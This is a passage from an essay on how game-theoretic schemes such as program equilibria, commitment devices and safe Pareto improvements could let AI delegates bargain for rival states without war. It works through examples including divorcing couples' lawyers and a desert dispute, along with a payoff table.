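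In the bargaining example, this covers every division from 0.3 to 0.7, so the governments still have to agree on which one to write into the program. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) raises this problem for such results in general. Each side may accept a deal only if it beats what that side expects without one, and each may expect to come out ahead without a deal. Even a side that does not expect this has a reason to claim that it does.

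Testing for an identical copy is also too strict in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle". If one government corrected a spelling mistake in its program, the two texts would no longer match, both delegates would act as hawks, and the states would go to war. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the other side's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment.

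To use Tennenholtz's method, states would have to show each other the whole program and prove that it was in control. With a language model, that means the weights, the instructions and any software around them. Two governments would be very unlikely to end up with identical files unless they built the system together. Each would also have a full copy of its rival's delegate and could search it for weaknesses.

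### Delegates that respond to the other side's delegate

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea from programs to any device, such as an agent, a contract or an advertisement, that can make one side's behaviour depend on the other's commitment. An earlier version, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, describes a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else. The couple would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma and both would be aggressive, but when they can hire these lawyers, both do best to choose a flexible one, and the lawyers cooperate. The lawyers need to recognise only each other's type, so small differences between them don't prevent cooperation.

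Conditional rules can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Two AI delegates ordered to respond one level more forcefully than the other side would have the same problem, and might escalate until they reached the highest level. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each side's commitment device respond to the other side's device rather than to the action that device finally takes. To use this approach, a government would have to specify in advance how its delegate would treat every kind of delegate the rival might appoint.

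With suitable commitment devices, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it can secure on its own, and either can still choose to play without a commitment. If the two sides cannot share the prize, such as an island that each wants whole, the devices can run a lottery that neither side controls. The theorem covers only two players who know each other's payoffs, but states often do not know how much their rivals want to avoid war, and a crisis may involve allies with delegates of their own.

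A state using such a device would have to prove how its delegate would behave towards counterparts it may never meet. When two flexible delegates cooperate, observers can't tell whether either would also cooperate with a hawk. If one would, the other government could gain by replacing its own delegate with a hawk. Inspectors would therefore have to test each delegate against simulated hawks as well as simulated partners.

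### Making a failed bargain less harmful

The previous two methods require the sides to agree on an outcome. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that help even when the sides cannot agree on one. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no side worse off, however the delegates would have played under the old instructions.

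In one example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it with the backing of an army or let the other country have it. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgement but cannot predict what they will decide. The parliaments could instead tell the commissions to raise no army, to press any demand by sending only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The table shows the countries' real payoffs.

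| Decision of the commissions | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it and the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions, but a clash now does no damage. In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the countries go to war one time in 16. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments do not need to know these odds, because the change never makes either country worse off.

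The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise, a country that kept its army could take the desert from one that had disarmed. The delegates must also treat an unarmed clash exactly as they would treat a war. It is doubtful that language models would, since they have acted differently in simulated crises when researchers changed the available options or the story. If one side's delegate gave less weight to the imaginary penalty, it would demand the desert more often, and the other side would lose more disputes.

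The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda suggests another version, in which the two sides bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. It mentions single combat as a possible precedent. With two hawks at −0.2, each state would average 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the loser would get nothing and could still expect 0.3 from a real war, so it would have a reason to reject the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes "renegotiation", in which programs work out what their original strategies would have led to, then replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. A replacement that gave the loser more than 0.3 would be easier to enforce than one that gave it nothing.

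A state might still refuse, because a rival that has less to fear from failed talks may send a tougher delegate. The agenda proposes that a state take part only if its rival makes the same demands it would have made had the state not joined. The two sides might also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

The desert example works because the countries have an unarmed option that they would not otherwise use, but some disputes offer no harmless substitute for war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that most earlier schemes offer no improvement of this kind in the ordinary game of chicken, where each driver can only swerve or go straight. They let the players pay each other, and in tests on 50,000 random games of each size, payments made such improvements considerably more common. Payments also tended to make it harder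 for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since a payment that benefits one side comes from the other.

Under any of these schemes, a state would have to show that its delegate was following the new instructions and would try as hard to avoid the substitute as a real war. The state would also have to show that it had not chosen a tougher delegate because failure had become safer. Inspectors could read the instructions and test the delegate's behaviour, but they would have little evidence of what the government would have demanded without the agreement.
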